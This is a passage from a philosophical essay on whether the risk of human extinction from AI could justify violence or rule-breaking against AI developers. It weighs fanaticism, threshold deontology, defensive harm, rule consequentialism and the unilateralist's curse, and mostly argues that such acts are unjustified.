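The catastrophic-risk premise weakens the objection, though. If the risk of extinction under the status quo were 20 percent instead of 1 percent, the status quo would give 80 percent of the future's potential value and the authoritarian government would still give 95 percent. Anyone who rejected the merger on consequentialist grounds would have to show that the damage would be much greater than 5 percent, that the new government would not remove the risk, or that some freer arrangement could reduce the risk nearly as well.

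### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If *V* can be as large as 10^50 lives, even a tiny *s* is enough to outweigh almost anything. Philosophers call this fanaticism, the view that for any certain good, however great, and any probability, however tiny, there is some prize large enough that the tiny chance of winning it is better. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives the example of a donor with $2,000. The donor can pay for bednets that are certain to prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. The research has the higher expected value, and still would if the bednets saved a billion people.

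Fear of AI is not fanatical under the catastrophic-risk premise, because the premise is that catastrophe has a substantial probability. The worry about fanaticism applies to *s*, the probability that an act would prevent the catastrophe. A person who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of extinction may have only one chance in a billion of preventing it by some desperate act. On a fanatical view, even that chance could outweigh any finite wrong, provided that *b* was smaller still.

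Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, though he admits his intuition is against it. He distrusts that intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk.

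Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. If one gamble is at least as good as another, multiplying all the prizes in both by the same number should not change that. He shows that an opponent of fanaticism must either reject this principle or let a tiny difference in probability outweigh an astronomical difference in value.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks wise because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of living another 10^50,000 years, and he dies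 that night.

The man has only three options. He can accept every swap in the series, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness and which is nearly the same as fanaticism. He can refuse to take a tiny extra risk at some point in the series, however much larger the prize becomes, which they call timidity. Or he can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They set the last option aside and argue that each of the other two is hard to accept.

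Recklessness leads to an obsession with infinity, because someone who prefers a tiny chance of a huge finite prize to any certain good must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite prize. This is awkward for anyone who dismisses objections about AI by appealing to the size of *V*. If a large finite *V* can outweigh every ordinary moral cost, then a remote chance of something infinite, such as eternal life in heaven, can outweigh *V*. Preventing extinction from AI would then matter mostly for its effect on the chance of the infinite prize.

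Timidity has its own costs, and they depend on how people justify it.

One way is to say that value has an upper limit, so that adding more lives eventually makes almost no difference to *V*, and *C* can outweigh a very small *s* − *b*. But for a wrong as bad as ten deaths to outweigh a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, *V* would have to be less than ten million deaths, far below the number of people alive. A more believable limit would give full weight to at least 8 billion people, so it would constrain only arguments that rely on much smaller probabilities or on enormous future populations.

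Beckstead and Thomas also object that a limit to how good things can get makes the value of helping people depend on distant events. If flourishing civilisations once existed in other galaxies, the universe might already be close to the limit, and lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty would be almost worthless. They are even more doubtful that there is a limit to how bad things can get, because extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

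Another way to justify timidity is to ignore very small probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. The simple version fails because people can divide any outcome into many slightly different ones, each too improbable to count. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties. Their version still has the strange consequence that, at the cut-off, a chance of creating 10^80 lives can be no better than a very slightly higher chance of creating one.

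Ignoring small probabilities also does less to restrain desperate acts than one might expect. Suppose people ignore probabilities below one in 100,000, and a tactic lowers the probability of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9999 percent, a reduction of one in a million. The probability of extinction is far above the cut-off with or without the tactic, so the reduction still counts in full. To dismiss the tactic, a person would have to ignore the one-in-a-million chance that it prevents extinction. But then a million people who each had one chance in a million of preventing a catastrophe would all have reason to do nothing. Anyone following this rule would also dismiss most letters to legislators, along with most acts of sabotage.

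Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three very plausible principles, including that any outcome could be made better or worse. This does not prove fanaticism true. According to *Summary*, a forum post on the paper, he thinks sceptics should prefer permissivism, a middle position on which people's preferences are incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. If he is right, a sincere believer in AI risk could decline a long shot without being irrational.

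Even a full defence of fanaticism would not show that people may do wrong for a tiny chance of saving the world. Wilkinson's argument is about which option is better. Beckstead and Thomas say they are not committed to the view that one ought always to choose the better prospect, and they describe their test cases as free of rights violations. Getting from "this gamble is better" to "I may harm someone to take it" also requires consequentialism.

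### When nobody knows whether a tactic helps

The calculations so far use exact values for *s* and *b*, which nobody has. One response is to make a best guess anyway. A person might think that a tactic is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by one in a million. The two possibilities then cancel out, however large *V* is. Only −*C* remains, so the tactic is a wrong with no expected benefit.

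That result is fragile. If the person shifts to 51 percent for helping and 49 percent for harming, the expected gain is 160 lives, which outweighs a wrong as bad as ten deaths. The person would then commit the wrong because of a hunch that differs from ignorance by one percentage point. Beckstead and Thomas remark that when tiny changes in probability decide a high-stakes choice, it is natural to worry about how reliable one's evidence and one's own mind are. Errors in the estimate may also be biased, especially for people who already want to act.

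Another response is to admit that the evidence supports only a range of values for *s* and *b*. Suppose *s* could be anything from zero to three in a million, and *b* anything from zero to five in a million. With 8 billion lives at stake, the net effect before counting *C* is between a loss of 40,000 expected lives and a gain of 24,000. If *V* were a thousand times larger, it would be between a loss of 40 million and a gain of 24 million. Higher stakes widen the range, but it still includes zero.

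Philosophers disagree about what to do in such cases. On some of the proposals Wilkinson mentions, the ranking of the options is indeterminate. If so, no one can justify harming someone by pointing to the stakes, because the stakes are an equally good reason not to. But the calculation does not show that holding back is better either, since holding back might mean missing a gain of 24,000 lives. Anyone who thinks the harmful act is clearly wrong here needs a reason from outside the calculation, such as a duty not to harm people without good grounds.

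A more cautious rule is to compare options by their worst credible result. This would rule out the tactic in this example, which might lose 40,000 expected lives. It would not favour doing nothing in general, because under the catastrophic-risk premise, doing nothing leaves a substantial chance that everyone dies. Even a very cautious person should prefer another measure to inaction if there is good evidence that its *s* is larger than its *b*.

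Uncertainty also makes information valuable. Take a tactic that is equally likely to lower the risk by three in a million or to raise it by three in a million. Using it at once has an expected value of −*C*. If people could first find out which effect it has, and use it only if it helps, they would save 12,000 lives in expectation, less half of *C*. Even with a 50 percent chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime, waiting would still save 6,000 lives in expectation, less a quarter of *C*. Waiting does much more harm when people already have good reason to think a measure helps. If its *s* − *b* is one in a million, missing the chance to use it means 8,000 more expected deaths.

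## Do moral limits give way when everyone's life is at stake?

Deontologists believe that a killing can be wrong even when a tactic's expected benefits outweigh its harms. But they disagree about whether such limits still hold when respecting one might mean that everyone dies.

### Limits without exceptions

Absolutists think some acts are never permissible, whatever the result. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defended this view in her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy". *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes the essay's list of acts that the Hebrew-Christian tradition forbade "whatever consequences threaten", which includes choosing to kill the innocent for any purpose, however good. In 1956 Anscombe had opposed Oxford University's honorary degree for Harry Truman because he ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

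*Two Cases of Moral Corruption* recounts Anscombe's remark that anyone who really wonders whether we should execute the innocent shows "a corrupt mind". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this attitude as an impatient way of stating absolutism. Her remark does not help a frightened person who sincerely asks whether the end of the world is an exception.

Anscombe's list of absolute prohibitions is short and leaves out most damage to property. *Are There Any Intrinsically Unjust Acts?* describes her example of taking someone else's machine without permission, which is normally unjust, but a person may blow the machine up if the explosion would divert a flood. An absolutist therefore has no automatic objection to destroying a data centre. But the explosion in Anscombe's example does divert the flood, whereas Yudkowsky argues that destroying a data centre would be futile because the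 others would keep running.

During the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1972) argued in *War and Massacre* that some restrictions on warfare have a moral basis that does not depend simply on their usefulness. According to a blog summary of the essay, *Nagel, "War and Massacre"* (2006), a utilitarian sees himself as a benevolent bureaucrat distributing benefits to countless people, while an absolutist sees himself as one small person among others who owes a justification to the particular people he affects. On this view, someone who kills an innocent programmer to delay superintelligence may be able to justify the killing by the number of lives it could save, but cannot justify it to the programmer.

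Critics reply that an absolutist cares more about keeping a clean moral record than about 8 billion deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many find this concern narcissistic. Some deontologists avoid the charge by basing the limit on the victim's right not to be used as a mere means to other people's good. The 8 billion have rights too, but if anyone violates them, it is whoever builds the lethal system, not the person who refuses to kill the programmer.

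That answer is hard to accept when refusing really would mean that everyone dies, and Nagel did not think it removed the difficulty. *Nagel's absolutism*, a set of university course notes, explains his idea of a moral blind alley, an extreme situation in which both doing the forbidden act and not doing it would be wrong. Nagel's absolutist can thus admit that refusing to kill is terrible without agreeing that killing is permissible.

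### Limits with a threshold

Threshold deontologists try to avoid both extremes. The legal philosopher Michael Moore set out the best-known version in a 1989 article on torture. Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* describes it as the view that nobody may kill or torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but that the same act becomes permissible, and may even be a duty, if it would save enough people.

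Larry Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If the limit gives way at 1,000 lives, why not at 900 or 2,000? A threshold also has the strange result that putting more people in danger can make a killing permissible. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger. Nobody may kill an innocent person to save them. But if someone puts one more person in danger, the killing becomes permissible, and it saves all 1,000.

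One reply is that many useful distinctions have no exact boundary. A country can set the voting age at 18 without believing that people change on their 18th birthday. This explains why nobody can name the exact number of deaths that would override a moral limit, but it doesn't explain why a limit that holds even when 900 people would die should ever give way.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), a chapter in a volume that Heidi Hurd edited, argues that whether thresholds are ad hoc depends on how one understands a more basic issue in deontology. One such issue is whether a moral limit cancels the reasons on the other side or merely outweighs them. If it cancels them, a threshold does look ad hoc. If it outweighs them, a large enough opposing reason can outweigh the limit, and the threshold is the point where that happens. The drawback of the second view is that it comes close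 to consequentialism with a heavy penalty for one's own wrongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some versions of threshold deontology may give exactly the same verdicts as such a theory.

It is also unclear what happens once the stakes pass the threshold. If consequentialism takes over completely, people may do anything that even slightly improves the odds of preventing the disaster. A more cautious threshold deontologist can say that the limit still counts, and that people may cross it only as far as they must to prevent the disaster. On this view, even if it is permissible to torture one person to find a bomb, it is wrong to torture a second to find it five minutes sooner, unless those minutes matter.

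### A huge stake and a small chance

Philosophers usually state these thresholds for cases in which the terrible act is sure to work. Suppose the limit against killing an innocent person gives way when one million lives are at stake. Under the catastrophic-risk premise, 8 billion lives are at stake, which is 8,000 times the threshold. But if the killing has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting the catastrophe, the expected number of lives saved is 80,000, less than a tenth of the threshold.

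For a threshold deontologist, the answer depends on whether the threshold applies to the number of lives at stake or to the number an act is expected to save. Counting only the lives at stake has absurd results, because an act with one chance in a trillion of helping would pass as easily as one that was certain to help. The limit would disappear for everybody as long as the danger lasted. Expected lives saved is a better measure. If the threshold is one million lives and about eight billion people are at risk, an act would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 8,000, after subtracting any risk it adds by backfiring.

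Alexander's objection matters more here than it did for the size of the stakes. Eight billion lives exceed any threshold that a person is likely to propose, but the threshold's exact location determines how much an act must reduce the risk to be permissible. A threshold of 1,000 lives would require a reduction of only 1 in 8 million, and a threshold of a billion would require 1 in 8. Two threshold deontologists could therefore agree about all the facts and still disagree about whether an act was permissible.

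Counting future people would remove the limit almost entirely. If 10^50 future lives are at stake, a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving them is worth 10^45 lives, far above every threshold. Moore's view offers a reason to resist this, because on Alexander's account of it, the limit gives way especially when crossing it averts horrible consequences, as opposed to making people well off. The death of everyone now alive is plainly horrible, but it is less clear that never being born is horrible for anyone. A threshold deontologist can therefore reasonably count only people who already exist toward the threshold.

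Using expected savings becomes uncomfortable when the harm is also uncertain. If a certain killing requires saving a million lives, an act with a 1 percent chance of killing somebody would seem to require saving only 10,000, so an expected saving of 80,000 would be more than enough. Deontologists have to permit some risks, or they would have to forbid driving a friend to the airport. But they may also hold that recklessly endangering a person can wrong that person even if no harm results, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains.

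A group could also try to pass the threshold by adding several acts together. Thirteen killings, each expected to save 80,000 lives, would save 1.04 million in expectation, although no single killing would be permissible. A deontologist should reject this addition because each victim has a separate claim not to be killed, so each killing would have to meet the threshold of a million lives on its own.

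### When nobody knows who is innocent

Absolutists have another problem with risk, because they forbid killing the innocent but an agent may not know whether a particular person is innocent. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue that absolutism cannot handle this. In their example, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. He accepts that he may shoot a murderer but must never shoot somebody who is endangering others by accident, and he can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately.

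Suppose he may shoot a skier if the probability that the skier is innocent is below 5 percent, and that this probability is 4 percent for each of the two skiers. He may then shoot either one. But the probability that at least one is innocent is nearly 8 percent, so he may not shoot both. It would be strange if each shot were permissible but shooting both were not. It would be just as strange if he could shoot both with separate bullets but not with a single bullet.

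In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) answer that the risk should be measured separately for each person whose rights are at stake. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither faces more than a 4 percent risk of wrongful death. One problem with this answer is that an agent would have to expose a huge number of people to risks just under the limit rather than one person to a risk just over it, even if someone in the larger group was almost certain to die. The difficulty also returns when an agent imposes several small risks on the same person.

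An absolutist has no easy way around the problem. Huemer (2010) points out in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that if a prohibition rules out any chance of violating it, nearly everything is wrong. No court could punish anybody, because some of the people it convicted would be innocent. If the prohibition applies only when the agent is certain of violating it, it will almost never apply. Any threshold in between raises the problem of the skiers again. The argument also affects lawful force, because airstrikes on data centres authorised by a treaty would eventually kill an innocent person.

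The traditional answer for war is the doctrine of double effect. It forbids intending the death of an innocent person, but sometimes permits an act with a good aim that will foreseeably cause such a death. An absolutist could then accept a treaty-enforcement strike on a building that looks empty while rejecting an attack meant to kill researchers. But the doctrine does not settle the marksman's case, because he intends to shoot the skier and is unsure only whether the skier is guilty.

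The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to state absolutism in numbers by capping the value of saving lives. Suppose saving any number of people is worth at most 100 units, and killing an innocent person counts as a loss of 1,000. Then nobody may knowingly kill an innocent person, even to save the world. But if killing someone is sure to save the world, the killer may accept up to a 10 percent risk that the target is innocent. If the killing has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, its expected benefit is at most 0.001 units, and the acceptable risk falls to one in a million.

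Nobody could be that confident of an AI developer's guilt. Some developers may know their work could kill everyone and not care. Others have examined the arguments and think the danger is small, or took the job to make the systems safer. An attacker would know less about their beliefs than the marksman knows about the skiers.

### Supreme emergency and dirty hands

The political theorist Michael Walzer allows a narrower exception than an ordinary threshold does. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a political community may override the ban on killing civilians in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. His example is Britain in 1940 and 1941, when it faced Nazi Germany without strong allies and had hardly any means of attack other than bombing cities. He thinks Britain could claim the exception then, but not later in the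 war, after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined and Britain had other ways to win.

Human extinction easily meets Walzer's condition of gravity, but it does not automatically meet his condition of imminence, because the catastrophic-risk premise gives no date. A defender of emergency measures could reply that the last chance to prevent a disaster may come long before the disaster itself. This is a good objection to a purely chronological test, since it would be foolish to wait until a superintelligence had escaped control before calling the danger imminent. But anyone who makes this argument has to show that no other chances remain. Britain's situation changed within two years, and it then no longer had an excuse for bombing civilians.

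Walzer also grants the exception to communities, acting through their leaders. He doesn't think individuals may kill innocent people to save themselves, and he admits it is hard to explain why a community may do more. His argument doesn't support a lone attacker, who represents nobody, even if everything the attacker believes about AI is true. A government can at least claim to represent the people it is trying to save, but it still has to justify killing civilians.

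In his 1973 essay on "dirty hands", Walzer argues that even a justified act may leave real guilt. He imagines a politician who opposes torture but orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in a city. Walzer thinks the politician may have been right to give the order but has still done something wrong. A good politician will therefore feel guilty, and his guilt will be warranted, not just a useful habit.

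Many philosophers find this contradictory, since someone who does what they ought to do seems to have nothing to feel guilty about. On a less paradoxical version, an overridden duty still has consequences. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help in an emergency owes an explanation and perhaps compensation, even though breaking it was right. Similarly, the tortured man's family could still have a justified complaint even though the operation succeeded.

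Officials may find it easy to ignore such complaints. Nagel observes in *Ruthlessness in Public Life* that people who commit public crimes often don't seem fully responsible for them, because they are filling roles. The idea of dirty hands makes it harder to use an official role as an excuse. A minister who approved a strike on a foreign data centre could not blame the deaths of its cleaners on the treaty alone.

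The idea can also appeal to people for the wrong reason. Walzer admired the assassins in an Albert Camus play who accept execution as punishment for killing. Someone who expects to die or go to prison for a killing may feel that this sacrifice makes it noble. But accepting guilt doesn't justify an act. In Walzer's example, the politician feels guilty about the wrong that remains after he has shown that torture was necessary. If it was unnecessary, the torture was unjustified, however guilty he feels.

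### Force in defence of others

An advocate of force may say that these limits protect innocent people, and that anyone who endangers humanity is not innocent. This argument relies on the ethics of defensive harm, which explains why a person may injure an attacker to protect a victim. Philosophers commonly place four conditions on such harm. The target must be liable, meaning they have lost their usual right not to be harmed in this way. The harm must be necessary, meaning no less harmful method would work. It must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. It must also have a reasonable chance of success, though some philosophers treat this as part of necessity.

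The gravity of the threat bears mainly on proportionality. If injuring one person would save 8 billion, the injury is not excessive. But the number of lives at stake does not establish who is responsible for the danger, whether another method exists, or whether the injury would prevent anything. Proportionality also depends on how much the act reduces the danger. If it lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion, the expected benefit is eight lives saved.

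Liability is the most disputed of the conditions. Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that people can become liable by being morally responsible for a threat of wrongful harm, even if they are not much to blame. He applies this to a careful driver whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. On McMahan's view, the driver chose a slightly risky activity and so should bear the harm if it goes wrong. Other philosophers deny that the driver has lost any rights.

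A believable theory of who is liable to attack has to consider how much each person contributes to the risk and how much that person could reasonably have known. McMahan's account might seem to make many AI workers liable because they choose to do risky work. But a modern AI system depends on thousands of contributors, including chip designers, investors and customers who pay a monthly fee. If any small contribution were enough, a large share of the population would be liable.

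Replaceability affects the other conditions more than it affects liability. If ten soldiers form a firing squad and any one of them would be enough to kill the prisoner, none can escape responsibility by pointing to the other nine. But killing one soldier would not save the prisoner, because the other nine would still fire, so it fails the success condition even if that soldier was liable. The same would be true of killing an AI researcher whose colleagues would soon complete the work.

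An attacker might hope to frighten the victim's colleagues into stopping. Replacing the victim would not defeat that purpose, but the violence would no longer be defence against the victim's own dangerous act. It would use the victim as a means of controlling other people, which is what many deontologists most firmly reject.

Untried lawful means matter because force is unnecessary if a less harmful method would reduce the risk as much. People don't have to keep trying hopeless options, such as lobbying when every legislature in the world has refused to act and cannot be persuaded. But a law's failure to pass so far is weak evidence that it never will. And a private person who declares the law hopeless is making a decision that everyone else has an interest in making too.

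The best argument against strict limits starts with an engineer who is about to switch on a system that he and everyone else in the room expect to kill everyone on Earth. He refuses to stop, nobody else could switch it on in his place, and there is no time to call for help. A colleague can stop him only by injuring him. Nearly any deontologist would permit the injury, and Anscombe's prohibition doesn't apply, because the engineer isn't innocent. An advocate of unlawful force can then argue that AI companies are doing the same thing more slowly. The advocate can add that waiting for the final moment may mean waiting too long, and that the staff can't defend themselves by saying they intend no harm, since reckless drivers usually intend none either.

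This argument shows that using force to stop a person from building AI would not be wrong in every imaginable case, but it does not justify attacks on today's developers. The colleague knows what the system will do, who is about to start it and that stopping this one person will end the danger. In reality, people disagree about all of these things, and injuring one person would not end the danger. Force is even harder to justify long before a catastrophe, because it is harder to identify who would cause it and lawful means have more time to work.

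The slow version of the argument does support lawful force. A regulator can order all the companies in its territory to stop at the same time, without first proving that any employee deserves to be hurt. Ordering a halt to a dangerous project needs far less justification than injuring someone, though whether an emergency entitles the state to suspend ordinary rights is a separate question.

### What high stakes do require

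The most influential attempt to connect high stakes with duty is the stakes-sensitivity argument in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). The paper defends longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many of our choices. Greaves and MacAskill recognise that a deontologist may agree that an option has the best outcome and still deny that anybody ought to choose it, and they use the argument to try to close this gap.

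Greaves and MacAskill's main premise is that one ought to choose a near-best option if the stakes are very high, no serious side constraints apply, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They add that the most important decisions people face today, such as where to give money and which career to pursue, meet these conditions. It follows that people ought to choose a near-best option in those decisions.

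They support the premise with familiar examples. Most people think Immanuel Kant was wrong to forbid lying even to save a friend's life. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and accept serious danger. If high stakes can override comforts and minor duties, a deontologist has to be at least somewhat sensitive to the stakes.

The condition about side constraints keeps the argument from justifying violence. Greaves and MacAskill consider whether their view might excuse atrocities such as the guillotine of the French Revolution, and they think it doesn't. They find absolutism, or something close to it, much more plausible for very serious constraints. They also think there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. France, for instance, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

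Their claim about alternatives is easier to make about the past. People who supported the Terror presumably thought the Revolution would fail without it. But the claim mainly serves to put the burden of proof on the person who wants to cross a serious limit, and being unable to think of an alternative does not meet that burden.

The premise doesn't cover cases where a serious constraint applies. A threshold deontologist can accept it and also hold that extreme stakes override serious constraints. *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, a forum post, calls the principle extremely modest because moderate deontologists already allow such overriding. So the argument neither proves that violence is always wrong nor gives a reason for violence.

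A different objection comes from people who refuse to add up small benefits to many individuals. Suppose an act kills an innocent person but lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The victim loses their life, while everyone else's chance of survival improves by only 1 in 100,000. If we compare their claims one at a time, the victim's is by far the strongest, however many people benefit. Even if the act cut the risk by 50 percentage points, each beneficiary's claim would be only half as strong as the victim's.

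Greaves and MacAskill think that refusing to add up benefits has unacceptable results. A British man who fought in the Second World War would have made almost no difference to any particular stranger's prospects, yet he may have had a duty to fight. The example is a good reason to count small benefits when deciding what people must sacrifice for others, but a weaker reason to count them when deciding whom people may kill, because the man was asked to risk his own life.

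The catastrophic-risk premise therefore changes duties of personal sacrifice more than it changes limits on harming others. Someone who accepts it can hardly treat a comfortable salary as reason enough to keep doing work that raises the risk. Breaking a minor duty also becomes much easier to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sliding-scale version of threshold deontology, on which lesser wrongs have lower thresholds. Suppose breaking a confidentiality agreement becomes permissible to save ten lives, and killing becomes permissible to save one million. With 8 billion lives at stake, an engineer who breaks the agreement to warn a regulator needs to lower the risk by only 1 in 800 million, while someone who kills would have to lower it by 1 in 8,000.

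Strict absolutists about killing the innocent don't change their verdict when everyone's life is at stake, and people who compare claims one by one hardly change theirs. Threshold deontologists change theirs most, because they accept that killing could be permissible if it had a good enough chance of preventing extinction and no better option remained. But a reduction of 1 in 8,000 is an enormous effect for one person's crime to have on the future of a worldwide industry. For a minor breach such as the engineer's, the required benefit is so small that the decision depends almost entirely on whether the warning would do more good than harm.

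## Can people be trusted to judge that the end justifies the means?

A threshold deontologist might permit a killing that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 8,000, and a consequentialist might permit one that lowers it by much less. Neither view helps people who can't tell whether their act would lower the risk by the required amount. Some consequentialists therefore argue for firm rules against killing, stealing and lying, on the grounds that people who think they have found a justified exception are usually wrong.

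### Standards of rightness and methods of decision

A standard of rightness explains what makes an act right, while a method of decision is a way of choosing what to do. The best method may not refer to the standard. For example, an investor who wants the highest return may do best by never trying to pick the best shares.

Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why calculating the value of each act is a bad way to make decisions, even for a consequentialist. People rarely know all their options or the probability of each result, and finding out can take more time and effort than the choice is worth. They also tend to underestimate the harm to others from acts that benefit themselves. If everyone knew that others would steal or attack whenever their calculations favoured it, nobody could trust anyone. Hooker says virtually all consequentialists recommend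 living by common-sense rules instead.

A method can also be right nearly every time and still be a bad one. Hooker compares a method that leads to 990 ideal acts and 10 disasters with one that leads to 1,000 acts, each slightly worse than ideal. The second may well do more good.

Act consequentialists use rules only as a method for deciding what to do. If an employee truthfully admits to leaving work early when a lie would have had slightly better results, they have to say that the employee followed the right method but did the wrong thing. Rule consequentialists avoid this split by making rules part of the standard of right and wrong. On Hooker's version, an act is wrong if the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone internalized it forbids the act. The idea goes back at least to 1712, when the philosopher George Berkeley wrote that "our practice must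 be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

Critics call rule consequentialism incoherent, because someone who cares most about good results should break a rule whenever doing so would produce better results. Hooker replies that people can accept the theory because it fits their considered moral judgements better than rival theories do, rather than because they care most about good results.

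Rule consequentialism may still permit drastic acts, however. Hooker thinks the best code would include an overriding rule to prevent disasters, and human extinction would be a disaster. Woodard (2022), in *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists*, quotes his view that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, but only a "much larger disaster" can justify seriously injuring innocent people. Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, adds that the boundary will often be vague, because people could not learn a code that gave an exact threshold for every rule and situation.

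The disaster rule is less permissive than it looks, because Hooker judges a code by what happens when nearly everyone accepts it, including people who are wrong about which disasters are coming. A rule that let anyone kill when convinced that it would save humanity would allow killing by people who fear AI, and also by people who think that anyone who delays AI is murdering the patients it would cure. A code with better results would probably require more than conviction, such as evidence checked by other people.

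### Corrupted hardware

Yudkowsky's October 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* gave a more psychological argument for firm rules. He thinks evolution shaped people to believe sincerely that they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use it for themselves. The Alignment Forum's *Ethical injunction* summarises the explanation from a related post, which is that people who look corrupt have trouble gaining power, and the easiest way not to look corrupt is to believe honestly that one won't be. If so, sincerely intending to use power well does not prevent people from abusing it.

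Yudkowsky calls this running on corrupted hardware. He proposes a rule that sounds paradoxical. People should never cheat to gain power, even when the tribe would benefit, because the tribe does better if everyone follows that rule. He advises against wording the rule as a ban on acts that merely *seem* beneficial, because people would answer that their own act really is beneficial.

Yudkowsky then imagines a philosopher who asks whether to push one person in front of a train to save five, and stipulates that the push is certain to work. A human being could answer that nobody with corrupted hardware can be that certain. Yudkowsky admits that this seems like a dodge, since people can be forced into such choices. He bases the prohibition on consequentialist reasoning one level up, about which habits of thought have good results, and denies that it is right in itself.

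The evolutionary story is speculative, and Yudkowsky mentions supporting historical statistics without giving any. But the argument depends only on people erring mostly in one direction. He illustrates this with imaginary creatures that have the opposite bias and exaggerate the harm they do to others. They would need a rule that they should benefit themselves even when it seemed wrong, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen. His account fits people who expect to gain power better than it fits people who expect to go to prison, although anger, fear and the wish to be a hero can also distort judgement.

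*Ethical Injunctions*, which Yudkowsky published six days later, adds a reason unrelated to selfishness. An ethical injunction is a rule against doing something even when it seems to be the right thing to do. He thinks such rules make sense for what he calls black-swan bets, acts that sometimes go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. A person may win several of these bets and then lose more than all their winnings on a single one.

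After the attack on Altman's home, David Krueger, an AI researcher who campaigns for action on AI risk, gave reasons to see political violence as a bet of this kind. He warned that it would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent, and turn AI into a security matter the public could no longer oversee. He counts attacks on property as violence, partly because they are hard to contain. Owners may defend their property with force, and a person who sets fire to a building can't be sure it is empty.

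Krueger had also seen that a commitment to nonviolence can be unreliable. In 2025 he called AI companies to warn their security teams about a former leader of the protest group Stop AI, who had disappeared after suggesting that he might turn violent. The group had an explicit policy of nonviolence. Someone planning an attack would have to estimate every danger on Krueger's list, and most of them are reactions by other people whom the attacker cannot control, though the list does not show that violence always backfires.

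### Ten people who can each act alone

Even unbiased people will do too much harm if each acts on their own judgement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody.

Suppose ten people could each carry out a harmful act, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The probability that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so the probability that at least one of them acts is about 65 percent. If they took a majority vote and kept to it, the act would go ahead only if at least six of them were wrong, which has a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

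More generally, if *N* people each have a probability *e* of making the mistake, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. If a thousand people each have a 0.1 percent chance of making it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them will act. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner is usually the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the person who acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate.

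The figure of 65 percent depends on the ten people judging independently. If they had all learned what they know from the same few essays, they would tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that somebody acts would be closer to 10 percent. But a vote would then protect them less, because one bad argument could mislead the majority.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a real choice of this kind. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and prompted Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, believing that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but he acted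 from fear of a catastrophe and came to think he had misjudged it.

They suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If that is impossible or leaves them divided, each can assume that everyone else has judged the act to be harmful, because one person's decision to go ahead makes a difference only in that case. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone would act on any positive estimate of the act's value, but each person in a group of four should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

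The simplest remedy is to keep disagreeing but leave the decision to the group. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or act only if they think a vote would go their way. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975, where they settled on guidelines.

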